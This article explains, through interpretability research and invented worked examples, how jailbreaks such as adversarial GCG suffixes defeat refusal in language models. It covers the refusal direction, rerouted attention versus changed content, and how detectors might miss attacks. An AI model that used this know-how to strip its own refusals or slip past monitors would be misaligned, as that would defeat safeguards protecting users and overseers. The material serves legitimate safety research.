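# How jailbreaks work inside language models: redirected attention and changed content

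## Jailbreaks, attention and the residual stream

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies train chat models first to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The second stage does not erase what the model learned in the first, and users and researchers have found many prompts that bring it out. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model as well as its answers, offers two accounts of why these prompts work. One is that the prompt draws attention away from the harmful words, and the other is that it changes what goes into the model's internal representation of the request. Both accounts concern particular parts of the model, so it helps to see first how those parts handle a request that the model refuses.

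### A refused request, from first token to last

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to write a defamatory article about a U.S. president and heroin. After a fair amount of computation, the model began its reply with "I cannot create content that defames".

The software around the model puts the request into a chat template, a fixed frame of markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's begins. The whole text is then cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is converted to a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every later component adds its output to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer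 Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Anything a component adds to it stays there unless a later component cancels it. These additions, described by their direction and size, are the written content.

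Each layer of the model has two parts: attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP as a kind of memory made up of many pattern detectors, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly its pattern is present. An MLP at the word "defamatory" can therefore add information about that word to the stream, but only an attention head can carry the result to a later token.

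Attention heads cannot read from later tokens, so the template tokens before the request hold no information about it. The final template tokens, which come after the request, can gather information from all of it. In Llama 3, they include a marker for the end of the user's turn, the word "assistant" and a line break. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score for "I" or "Sorry" is also a sum, and a researcher can calculate how much each head and MLP layer contributed to it.

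In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how much those few template tokens matter in six open chat models. They used activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run into another to test what it causes. While the model processed a harmful request, they took one region of the prompt at a time and replaced what the attention heads copied from it with what they would have copied had the request been harmless. Doing this for the template region at a small number of heads moved the model a long way towards compliance. Doing it for the request itself had little effect, even though that region contained the harmful words. They measured compliance with a linear score on the final layer rather than from written answers, so the result concerns only the model's leaning as the answer starts. It suggests that by then the final template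 tokens already hold most of the information that determines whether the model complies.

The model's tendency to refuse builds up over many layers. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens, which translates the residual stream at a middle layer into a next-token prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a refusal's opening token rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose more for questions the model usually refuses than for questions it never refuses.

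### Where a head reads and what it copies

The output of one attention head at position *i* is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*)*W*<sub>OV</sub>, summed over every *j* ≤ *i*

Here *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j*, and *W*<sub>OV</sub> is a fixed matrix that picks out some of the information in it and re-expresses it in the form the head writes. The numbers *a*(*i*, *j*) are the attention weights, the shares, summing to one, that the head gives to each position. They come from a second matrix:

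*a*(*i*, *j*) = softmax of *x*(*i*)*W*<sub>QK</sub>*x*(*j*)ᵀ / √*d*

The matrix *W*<sub>QK</sub> scores how well the information sought at position *i* (the query) matches the information available at position *j* (the key). The constant *d*, the head's dimension, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one, so when one token gains attention, the others lose the same amount in total.

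The QK circuit determines which tokens an attention head reads from, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable and that neither can replace the other. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a head may give a token a large weight but copy almost nothing from it.

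A harmless example from Anthropic shows that changing the QK circuit alone can change a model's answer. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model supplied "Sally". Tracing what the heads copied shows that the name came from its earlier appearance, but not why the heads read from that token rather than another. Part of the reason was a feature on the earlier token that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the QK circuit of the relevant heads and left the token otherwise unchanged, the model produced generic names for aunts, even though "Sally" was still there to copy.

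That experiment isolates rerouting, which is a change in a head's attention weights while the content at each position stays fixed. In ordinary use, rerouting and changes in content are harder to separate because the QK circuit computes attention scores from the residual stream. New content written in an early layer can change which positions heads attend to in later layers, and a rerouted head writes different content to the residual stream for later layers to read.

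### The refusal direction

If refusal depends on what the residual stream holds, there should be something in the stream that differs between a request the model refuses and one it answers. Arditi and colleagues looked for it in the simplest way available. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, recorded the residual stream at the final template tokens in every layer, and for each layer and position took the difference of the averages:

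*r* = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. They tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and chose one as the model's refusal direction. They chose the vector that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

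They did this for 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, and tested each direction on fresh prompts. In the removal test, they subtracted the residual stream's component along the direction at every layer and position. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After the removal, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote the heroin article. In the addition test, they added the direction vector at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

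Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. A signal that merely accompanied refusal would also show up in the averages, but removing it would not make a model comply, and adding it would not make a model refuse a harmless request about yoga.

The direction's meaning is much less certain. In the data used to define it, the harmful instructions are also the refused ones, so Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the difference of averages could capture refusal, harm, danger, or some blend. They also present their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not apply to proprietary or larger models. A single direction also doesn't account for all of refusal in every model. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the written chain of thought in a reasoning model helps sustain refusal.

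### What the prompts look like

Researchers usually sort jailbreaks by appearance. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable and found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request. Most of the suffixes researchers have studied come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023. Role-play templates are ordinary prose and wrap the request in a fiction, typically one in which the model plays an assistant with no scruples. Many-shot prompts fill a long context with demonstrations before the real request, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that they succeed more often as the number of demonstrations grows. The last family keeps the request's meaning but changes its form, using a cipher, a poem, computer code or a language that the safety training covers less thoroughly.

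These types of jailbreak overlap. The test attacks in *TERM* (2026), a paper on a defence, include one that is found by automated search, like a GCG suffix, but reads as natural language. A jailbreak's appearance is also a poor guide to what happens inside the model, which is one reason to study the model's internals.

Changing a question's format can be enough to prevent a refusal, even with no attacker involved. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from a standard benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each in both open and multiple-choice form. The model almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even of questions it refused most of the time in open form. For those often-refused questions, the model's layer 11 activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open form (a cosine of 1 would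 mean perfect alignment). In multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts. The difference in Qwen3-8B had the same sign but was weak and noisy.

Most jailbreak attempts fail, at least on the models that interpretability researchers favour. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) started with roughly 10,000 attack samples and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. Findings about how successful jailbreaks work often rest on small, filtered samples like these, from models well behind the current ones.

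### Two hypotheses

The rerouting hypothesis holds that the harmful content can still be copied from the positions of the request, but the heads that would normally carry it forward attend to other tokens instead. It is most plausible for optimised suffixes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) argues that GCG suffixes take over attention, and that the suffixes that work on the most requests do so most strongly. Arditi and colleagues also saw attention move from the request to the suffix, in one small model with one suffix.

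According to the changed-content hypothesis, jailbreaks change what attention heads and MLP layers write to the residual stream. The heads may attend to the same positions as before, but the vector that reaches the final template tokens is smaller along the refusal direction or points elsewhere. Leong and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at those tokens. Successful attacks lowered, at every template position, the share of states that the classifiers marked as harmful. Under failed attacks, the share at the positions nearest the answer also started low but rose steeply in the middle layers.

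Researchers who favour the changed-content explanation disagree about what is lost. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have an internal signal that a request is harmful, distinct from the refusal direction, and that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal persists. *HARC* (2026), a proposal for more robust safety training, also treats the two as separate directions but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the model generates anything. Part of the disagreement may come from how the signals are measured. A classifier built from harmful requests that the model also refused, like the one Leong and colleagues used, could be detecting either signal.

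An example with invented numbers shows why the two hypotheses are easy to confuse. Suppose a head at the last template token puts 0.6 of its attention on the request, and the content it copies from there measures 5 units along the refusal direction. The head then writes 3 units along that direction. If a jailbreak cuts the attention to 0.1 without changing the content, the head writes 0.5 units. If it instead cuts the content to 0.8 units without changing the attention, the head writes 0.48. Measuring only the refusal direction at the last token would show nearly the same drop in both cases. The multiple-choice result is ambiguous in this way, because the low cosine shows that a signal is missing but does not by itself show how it went missing.

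Whether a jailbreak reroutes attention or changes content affects which detectors can catch it. Rerouting changes the attention weights, so a monitor that tracks them can detect it. A representation-level detector, a classifier or score that reads internal activations, could miss the attack at the last template token but still find the harmful content at the request's own tokens, where it is unchanged. If the content has changed but the attention has not, the attention weights look like those of an ordinary prompt, and the representation-level detector's success depends on which signal it reads. Yin and colleagues found that successful attacks suppress some heads that contribute to refusal while others, in the middle layers, stay active, so two detectors trained on the same model could perform very differently on the same attack.

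Refusals also shift attention, which further complicates monitoring it. In Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues followed one head in layer 17. At the last template token, this head attends to a concrete noun such as "tea" when the request is harmless and to the template word "assistant" when the request is harmful. An alarm that went off whenever attention left the words of the request would therefore go off for plain harmful requests that the model was about to refuse anyway.

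## How to separate a change of attention from a change of content

A jailbreak can change the total that a head writes along the refusal direction by changing the head's attention weights, the content it copies, or both, and these causes can't be distinguished from the total alone. A researcher who records the weights and the content, once when the model refuses and once when the jailbreak works, can use simple algebra to split the difference in the total into a part due to attention and a part due to content.

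### Three parts of a change

Let *c*(*j*) stand for the content that a head can copy from token *j*, measured along the refusal direction. A positive value pushes towards refusal and a negative value pushes against it. At the last template token, the head writes

*w* = Σ *a*(*j*) · *c*(*j*), summed over every token *j*

where *a*(*j*) is the attention weight on that token. If a second run has weights *a*′ and contents *c*′, the change in the head's write is exactly the sum of three terms:

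routing term = Σ (*a*′ − *a*) · *c*

content term = Σ *a* · (*c*′ − *c*)

interaction term = Σ (*a*′ − *a*) · (*c*′ − *c*)

The routing term is the effect of changing only the attention weights, which is rerouting in the strict sense. The content term is the effect of changing only the contents. The interaction term comes from tokens where both changed.

In this example, a model refuses a harmful request followed by a random suffix but complies with the same request followed by an adversarial suffix of equal length. The numbers are invented.

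| | Request | Suffix | Other tokens | Head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random suffix: attention weight | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Random suffix: content | +4 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Adversarial suffix: attention weight | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| Adversarial suffix: content | +4 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The head's write falls by 1.95. The request loses 0.35 of the attention, and its content is +4, so the routing term is −1.40. The suffix's content drops from 0 to −1, which at its old weight of 0.10 gives a content term of −0.10. The suffix also gains 0.45 of the attention while its content drops by 1, which gives an interaction term of −0.45.

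That last 0.45 depends on both factors. The suffix's negative content would hardly matter if the head still gave it a tenth of its attention, and the extra attention would add nothing if the suffix were still empty. Rerouting accounts for 95% of the change if the interaction is counted as routing, and 72% if it is counted as content. Rerouting is the main cause either way, but only because the suffix's content is small. With a suffix content of −4 and the same weights, the three terms become −1.40, −0.40 and −1.80. Rerouting then explains 89% of the change if the interaction is counted as routing but only 39% if it is counted as content, so two researchers with identical data could reach opposite conclusions.

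A researcher can make this choice without noticing. Putting the adversarial run's attention weights into the random-suffix run of the original example lowers the head's write from 2.00 to 0.60, a loss of 1.40. Putting the random-suffix weights into the adversarial run raises the write from 0.05 to 1.90, a gain of 1.85. Both are reasonable ways to test how much the weights matter, and their results differ by the interaction term. It is safest to report both results, or to report the interaction separately.

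The decomposition also covers only what attention heads write directly. An MLP layer has no attention weights, so any change in its output counts as changed content, even if its input changed only because an earlier head attended to different tokens.

### What a suffix cannot change

In the table, the request's content is +4 in both runs. A suffix cannot change this value, because it comes after the request and the model's causal mask gives every token after the current position an attention weight of zero. Before the first layer, the residual stream at a position depends only on the token there and its place in the text. Each layer then adds information only from that position and earlier ones, so the residual stream at the request's tokens never depends on the suffix.

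An appended suffix therefore doesn't change the residual stream at any token of the request, in any layer, or the keys and values that heads compute from those tokens. This holds as long as the tokenizer still splits the request into the same tokens.

A suffix can therefore change only how later tokens (its own and the final template tokens) distribute their attention and what they contribute. If a head stops carrying the request's +4 forward, its attention weights must have changed. The changed-content hypothesis can still be true of suffixes, but only at these later positions, because a suffix cannot change how the model represents the words of the request at their own positions.

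Text placed before the request, such as a role-play introduction or a long series of demonstrations, can change the request's own representation. The request's tokens can attend to that text, so their residual stream can change, and the +4 might fall to +1. A weaker contribution from the request could then be due to less attention, less content or both. Many templates put text on both sides of the request, and only the part in front can affect the request's representation.

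When a jailbreak turns a request into a cipher, a translation or a poem, the original tokens are gone, so researchers can't compare the two versions token by token. They can instead compare the total attention a head gives to the request and the average content it copies from it, weighted by attention. But a shift of attention within the request can then look like a change of content. Suppose a head gives 0.25 of its attention to one harmful word with a content of +8 and another 0.25 to the rest of the request, which has a content of 0. The total attention is 0.50 and the average content is +4. If 0.15 of the attention moves from the harmful word to the rest of the request, the total is still 0.50 but the average content falls to +1.6. The comparison would show only a change of content, although no token's content changed.

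### The attention that any added text takes

Any text added to a prompt takes some attention from the rest, harmful or not. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, worked out the effect for prefix tuning, a training method that gives each head some extra learned vectors to attend to. With the query unchanged, the head's new output is

(1 − λ) · (its old output) + λ · (what it copies from the additions)

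where λ is the share of attention that the additions receive. The softmax gives every available token a share above zero, so λ is never zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) spells out a consequence: within one layer, the additions shrink all the old weights by the same factor and leave the ratios between them unchanged.

In the worked example, the random suffix takes 0.10 of the attention. Without any suffix, the same formula gives weights of about 0.56 on the request and 0.44 on the other tokens, and the head's output is 2.22. The random suffix lowers this to 2.00 by taking attention, since it adds nothing to the output itself. A study that compared the adversarial suffix with the bare request would wrongly count that drop as part of the attack's effect.

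Longer additions usually take more attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that the attention pattern moves further from the original as a learned prefix gets longer. The extra attention need not have much effect. In one experiment in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026), all the vectors in a learned prefix were identical, so a longer prefix only added copies. Increasing the number of copies from 2 to 32 raised the prefix's share of attention from 0.191 to 0.296, but accuracy barely changed, from 0.641 to 0.645.

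The usual control is a random suffix of the same length. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on each of 128 harmful instructions three times: alone, with their adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of equal length. At the last token, the residual stream's similarity to the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial one. So dilution by extra text cannot explain the drop in that model. Matching the length also keeps the request the same distance from the final template tokens, which matters because many models adjust their attention scores for distance.

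Random characters are still a weak comparison, because the first tokens of an answer are likely to attend much more to a formatting instruction at the end of a prompt than to gibberish. An adversarial suffix could therefore draw more attention than random text but no more than an ordinary instruction. For this reason, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* uses a wider set of comparisons. It pairs 30 harmful requests with GCG suffixes, random text, irrelevant facts, formatting directives, demands that the answer open with a greeting, and other additions.

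### When earlier content redirects attention

The rule about ratios can also help us look for earlier changes. With the random suffix, the request and the other tokens receive 0.50 and 0.40 of the attention, a ratio of 5 to 4. If the adversarial suffix had taken 0.55 of the attention and changed nothing else, the remaining 0.45 would split in the same ratio, into 0.25 and 0.20. The actual weights are 0.15 and 0.30, a ratio of 1 to 2.

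If the other tokens all come before the suffix, their keys and the request's keys are the same in both runs. The matched length rules out an effect of distance, so the query at the last template token must have changed. Taking the suffix's share of attention as given, competition from the suffix accounts for −1.00 of the −1.40 routing term, and the changed query accounts for the other −0.40.

A head computes its query from the residual stream, so if the query at a token changes, earlier layers must have written something different there. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* likewise cautions that the ratios hold within a layer, but that additions in lower layers change the queries, keys and values in higher ones. For example, a suffix might write new content into the template tokens in layer 5, and that content might make a head in layer 12 attend less to the request.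 The routing term for the layer 12 head would be large, and rerouting would correctly describe what that head did, but the original cause would be a change of content.

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic showed this kind of chain in a harmless setting by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found some heads that attend from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and others that do so when the two clash. They then weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the input to these heads' queries. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the model's answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

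Their method for finding such causes breaks down the attention score before the softmax. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, to express the residual streams at the query and key tokens as sums of features with recognisable meanings. Multiplying these sums through *W*<sub>QK</sub> turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of a query-token feature and a key-token feature, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features leave out. The largest terms show why a head scores a token highly. Anthropic's earlier maps of model computations treated the attention weights as fixed and didn't explain them.

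Kamath and colleagues have not tried this method on a jailbreak in their case studies, but on a suffix jailbreak it could identify which features at the last template token lower the request's score. It would work less well when the request's score stays the same and the request loses attention only because the suffix scores higher. They still have to look for such competition by hand. They also suspect, but have not yet examined in detail, that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads compensate by attending to it. In the Aunt Sally experiment, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

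### What each measurement can separate

The standard tools of jailbreak research each measure something different in the worked example. Direct feature attribution, which Arditi and colleagues used, projects the output of each head and MLP layer onto the refusal direction. In the example, it would return 2.00 for the refused run and 0.05 for the jailbroken one. This is a good way to find which components stopped writing the signal, but the result is the product of attention weight and content, so it doesn't show which of them changed. Arditi and colleagues therefore also examined where the eight strongest heads were attending. The method also ignores indirect effects. If a head supplies information that a later component turns into a refusal signal, the method attributes the signal only to the later component.

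Token-level attribution measures each token's contribution separately. In the example, the request's contribution falls from 2.00 to 0.60 and the suffix's falls from 0 to −0.55. The causal mask prevents a suffix from changing the content of the request before it, so the request's entire loss of 1.40 comes from routing. The suffix's −0.55 combines the content and interaction terms. If the jailbreak came before the request, it could also change the request's content, so the 1.40 loss could come from routing, content or both.

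Some versions of the method add an ambiguity, because a negative score for the attack's tokens might mean that they carry a signal against refusal or only that they take up attention. Yin and colleagues take each token's content, subtract the head's average score on benign prompts, divide by the standard deviation of those scores and then multiply by the attention weight. Suppose the benign average and the standard deviation are both 1. A suffix with no content and 0.55 of the attention would then score −0.55. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* uses a related score that also multiplies weight by content, but it compares each group of tokens with the layer's whole attention output, without reference to refusal.

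Patching can show whether a contribution affects the answer, which attribution can't do because it only breaks down the results of a single run. The same paper copies the attention outputs at the final template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, which usually makes the failed attack succeed. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) patches one head at a time, copying its activation from a jailbroken run into a refused one. In the worked example, this replaces 2.00 with 0.05. If the model then complies, the head's output matters, but the copied output includes both the new attention weights and the new content.

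Attention knockout blocks one group of tokens from attending to another, and the softmax redistributes the freed attention among the tokens that remain. If a researcher blocked the suffix in this one head, the request's weight would rise from 0.15 to 0.33 and the head would write 1.33. This would both remove the suffix's negative content and return the attention it had taken. Researchers usually apply knockout in every layer at once. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the suffix in this way would have the same effect as deleting it, except that the distances between tokens would not change. Knockout is informative when it blocks only some paths. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* compares the path from the suffix to the final template tokens with the suffix's paths to the answer, and finds that the path to the template tokens is critical. This shows where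 the suffix has its influence, but not whether it works through weights or content.

### Patching weights and values separately

To separate the two factors by experiment, a researcher has to combine the attention weights from one run with the values from another. In the worked example, this means measuring the two mixed cases (0.60 and 1.90) as well as the two original ones (2.00 and 0.05). As of December 2026, no published jailbreak study appears to have done this, though two studies of plain harmful requests come close.

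Leong and colleagues patched only values, so their finding that the final template tokens matter more than the request itself is about content, at least in the heads they patched. They also replaced the template tokens' values with those from a harmless request throughout the model's answer. The models then complied with harmful requests about as often as under established jailbreaks, or more often. This shows that changed content is enough to cause compliance, but not that jailbreaks use it. Patching values also doesn't keep attention fixed everywhere, because the altered content can change where heads in later layers attend unless the researcher freezes their attention weights too.

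Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, compared two ways of disabling the heads that matter most for refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat. One multiplies the query or key matrix by a tiny number, which makes the head spread its attention evenly over all available tokens. The other multiplies the value matrix by a tiny number, which leaves the attention unchanged but shrinks what the head copies almost to nothing. They disabled one to five heads and tested the model on two sets of harmful requests. Flattening the attention increased the share of requests answered by an average of 0.68 on one set and 0.63 on the other. Shrinking the content increased it by 0.02 on one set and not at all on the other. When they chose heads separately for each request, the gap was smaller, with increases of 0.46 and 0.50 from flattening the attention and 0.22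 and 0.30 from shrinking the content.

This is the best direct evidence that where these heads attend matters more than how much they write, but it is hard to apply to jailbreaks. An adversarial suffix draws attention to particular tokens, while this intervention spreads it evenly. Flattening attention and shrinking content also produce top-ten lists of heads that overlap little. A head with flattened attention still writes something, which may give later layers misleading information, whereas other heads may compensate for one that writes almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy hides the importance of some heads when their content is shrunk.

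The missing experiment should be feasible for suffixes, because swapping an adversarial suffix for a random one of equal length leaves every other token in the same position. One obstacle is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, so patching the values for one head also changes the other heads in its group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models learn rules from examples, avoids this problem by patching each head's output, but here that would mix the effects of attention weights and content again. The study also mentions TransformerLens, a software library that gives each head its own copy of the shared matrices. The study's controls would be useful too. It repeats each patch on randomly chosen heads, and with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens.

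The experimenter would also have to read the answers. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), disabling the first attention layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B removed every refusal phrase from the model's output, but the model was producing strings of nonsense rather than complying. An automatic count of refusal phrases would score this as complete success.

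## How optimised suffixes take over attention

At the end of their study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues tested a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B and found early evidence of both mechanisms working together. The suffix sharply reduced the refusal signal at the last token, and the attention heads that normally write this signal stopped attending to the request.

### One suffix in a small model

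To find out why the signal had collapsed, Arditi and colleagues ranked the model's 384 attention heads by how much each wrote along the refusal direction when the model read a harmful instruction, then examined the top eight. These eight normally attend mostly to the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they wrote far less along the refusal direction, and much of their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix.

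A suffix can't change the content at the instruction's own tokens, so the heads copied less from those tokens only because their attention weights on them fell, which is rerouting in the strict sense.

Losing the instruction may not account for the whole effect, though. The heads now read from the suffix, whose tokens could hold content that points away from refusal. Arditi and colleagues didn't break the heads' output down by source token, so it's unclear from their results how much of the drop came from losing the instruction and how much from reading the suffix. They also picked only the heads that write most towards refusal on plain requests, so they would have missed any head that writes against refusal only when the suffix is present.

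Arditi and colleagues say that their analysis falls short of a comprehensive account and covers "a single model and a single adversarial example". Although they tested 128 instructions, they used the same suffix each time. That suffix was also atypical, since their acknowledgments describe it as universal for Qwen 1.8B, meaning that it works across many requests. If universal suffixes have an unusually strong effect on attention, as later work suggests, this experiment probably overstates what an ordinary suffix does.

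They contrast the heavy suppression of the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B with a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that adversarial suffixes hardly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

### From one suffix to 1,200

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the same effect on a much larger scale, with 1,200 suffixes and nearly 900,000 prompts. They started from the observation that GCG suffixes vary widely in universality, which is how well a suffix works across harmful requests it was not made for. They worked mostly on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and ran checks on other models.

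With this many suffixes, a researcher can test whether the ones that work more widely also do something different inside the model. Testing a single suffix could not show this, however many requests it was tried on.

How well general-purpose suffixes work also depends on the model. Arditi and colleagues list comparison figures from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own automatic judge. On Qwen 7B, general-purpose GCG suffixes had an attack success rate of 73.3%, close to the 79.5% for suffixes optimised separately for each request. On Llama-2 70B, the rates were 5.5% and 36.0% respectively. The same search method can therefore produce suffixes that generalise well in one model and hardly at all in another, so an explanation of universality found in Gemma2-2B may not apply equally to other models.

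### Cutting the path from suffix to template

Ben-Tov and colleagues found in a knockout experiment that the critical path ran from the suffix to the final template tokens, not directly to the answer. They call the mechanism shallow because it runs through the few tokens just before the answer.

Part of this result follows from how the model is built. A knockout in every layer leaves the final template tokens much as they would be for the bare request. The model refuses the bare request, so the first word of its answer should again begin a refusal. Answer tokens can still attend to the suffix, but by then the model has started to refuse.

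Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test with an affirmative opening already filled in. Because the first words are fixed, this version tests whether the rest of the answer depends on what the suffix added to the template tokens. But both versions cut the same connections, and cutting a connection removes everything that passes through it.

The worked example shows how much that is. The head there writes 2.22 along the refusal direction for the bare request and 0.05 with the adversarial suffix. A knockout in every layer would bring it back to 2.22, and the recovery has several sources:

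| Step | Attention on the request | Head writes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix in place | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Remove the suffix's content only | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Share its attention among the other tokens | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| Undo its effect on the query from earlier layers | 0.56 | 2.22 | 0.89 |

The first gain comes from a change in content and the second from a change in attention. The third is harder to classify because the head attends to the request again, which is a change in routing, but only because the suffix no longer writes content into the template tokens in earlier layers. The sizes of the gains also depend on the order of the steps. A knockout measures only their combined effect, so the result would look just as decisive if nearly all of it came from any one of the three.

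A less drastic intervention could separate the first step from the rest by setting the suffix's values to zero and freezing the attention weights. The heads would still attend to the suffix but copy nothing from it. In the example, the head would then write 0.60. If the model still complied, it would be because the heads attended less to the request. If it went back to refusing, the suffix's content must have been needed.

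### Copying a successful attack into a failed one

Knockout shows that the attack needs the path through the template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues used patching to test whether what arrives at those tokens is also enough for the attack to succeed. When they gave a failed attack the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack on the same request, the failed attack usually succeeded.

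Both prompts contain the same request followed by a suffix, so the request's own tokens hold the same content in both runs. The patch must therefore carry something that depends on the suffix.

However, the patch doesn't separate attention weights from content. It carries over any reduction in the successful attack's attention to the request, along with whatever the suffix contributed and any changes among the template tokens. The patched model would comply in the same way if the working suffix had only drawn attention away from the request, or if it had left attention unchanged and added a strong signal of its own.

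Interventions without a suffix can act at the same location. Leong and colleagues got models to comply with plain harmful requests by changing what the heads copied from the template region. So the final template tokens seem to be where a model's tendency to refuse can be changed, whether by a suffix or by other means. The patching experiment places suffix attacks there too, but the location is not evidence for rerouting.

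### How the dominance score works

Ben-Tov and colleagues' strongest claim is that GCG suffixes "hijack" how the final template tokens gather information. They measure this with a dominance score, which compares what one part of the prompt contributes to an attention layer's output with the whole output.

The calculation starts with a single head and a single source token. The head's attention weight on the token, multiplied by the content it copies from there, gives a vector:

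*y*(*h*, *j*) = *a*<sub>*h*</sub>(*j*) · *x*(*j*)*W*<sub>OV,*h*</sub>

Here *h* is the head and *j* is the source token, and the receiving position is one of the final template tokens. Adding these vectors over all heads in the layer, and over all tokens in a region *S* such as the suffix, gives the region's contribution:

*y*<sub>*S*</sub> = Σ *y*(*h*, *j*), summed over every head *h* and every token *j* in *S*

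The contributions of the request, the suffix and the remaining tokens add up to the layer's whole attention output, *y* (leaving aside any constant bias). The last step is to compare the part with the whole. A standard way to make such a comparison is to project one onto the other:

share of *S* = (*y*<sub>*S*</sub> · *y*) / (*y* · *y*)

In this form, the regions' shares sum to one. A region's share is high if its contribution is large and points the same way as the total, and negative if its contribution points against the total.

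GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as the other types of added text in the comparison, which included random strings, irrelevant facts and formatting directives. The instruction's contribution almost disappeared. This is good reason to think GCG suffixes do more than dilute the prompt.

If GCG suffixes score 1.5 times as high on dominance as the other additions, those additions still reach about two-thirds of the suffixes' level. Yet adding an irrelevant fact doesn't jailbreak a model, so high dominance can't be sufficient for compliance. Either dominance must pass a threshold between the two levels, or compliance depends on what the dominant text contributes.

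### What counts as hijacking

The word "hijacking" suggests that the suffix takes over the model's attention. Arditi and colleagues plotted the attention weights themselves, so the word is a fair description of their experiment. A dominance score supports a looser claim because it multiplies attention by content. A suffix can dominate a layer by taking most of the attention, or by having content so large that a little attention is enough.

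Here are two invented cases, with one attention head for simplicity. In both, the request's content measures 5 units along the refusal direction, the suffix's content points in an unrelated direction, and the other tokens contribute nothing.

| | Suffix takes the attention | Suffix has larger content |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the request | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Attention on the suffix | 0.60 | 0.10 |
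| Suffix's content | 5 | 180 |
| Request writes | 0.5 | 3 |
| Suffix writes | 3 | 18 |
| Suffix's share of the output | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Request's share of the output | 0.03 | 0.03 |

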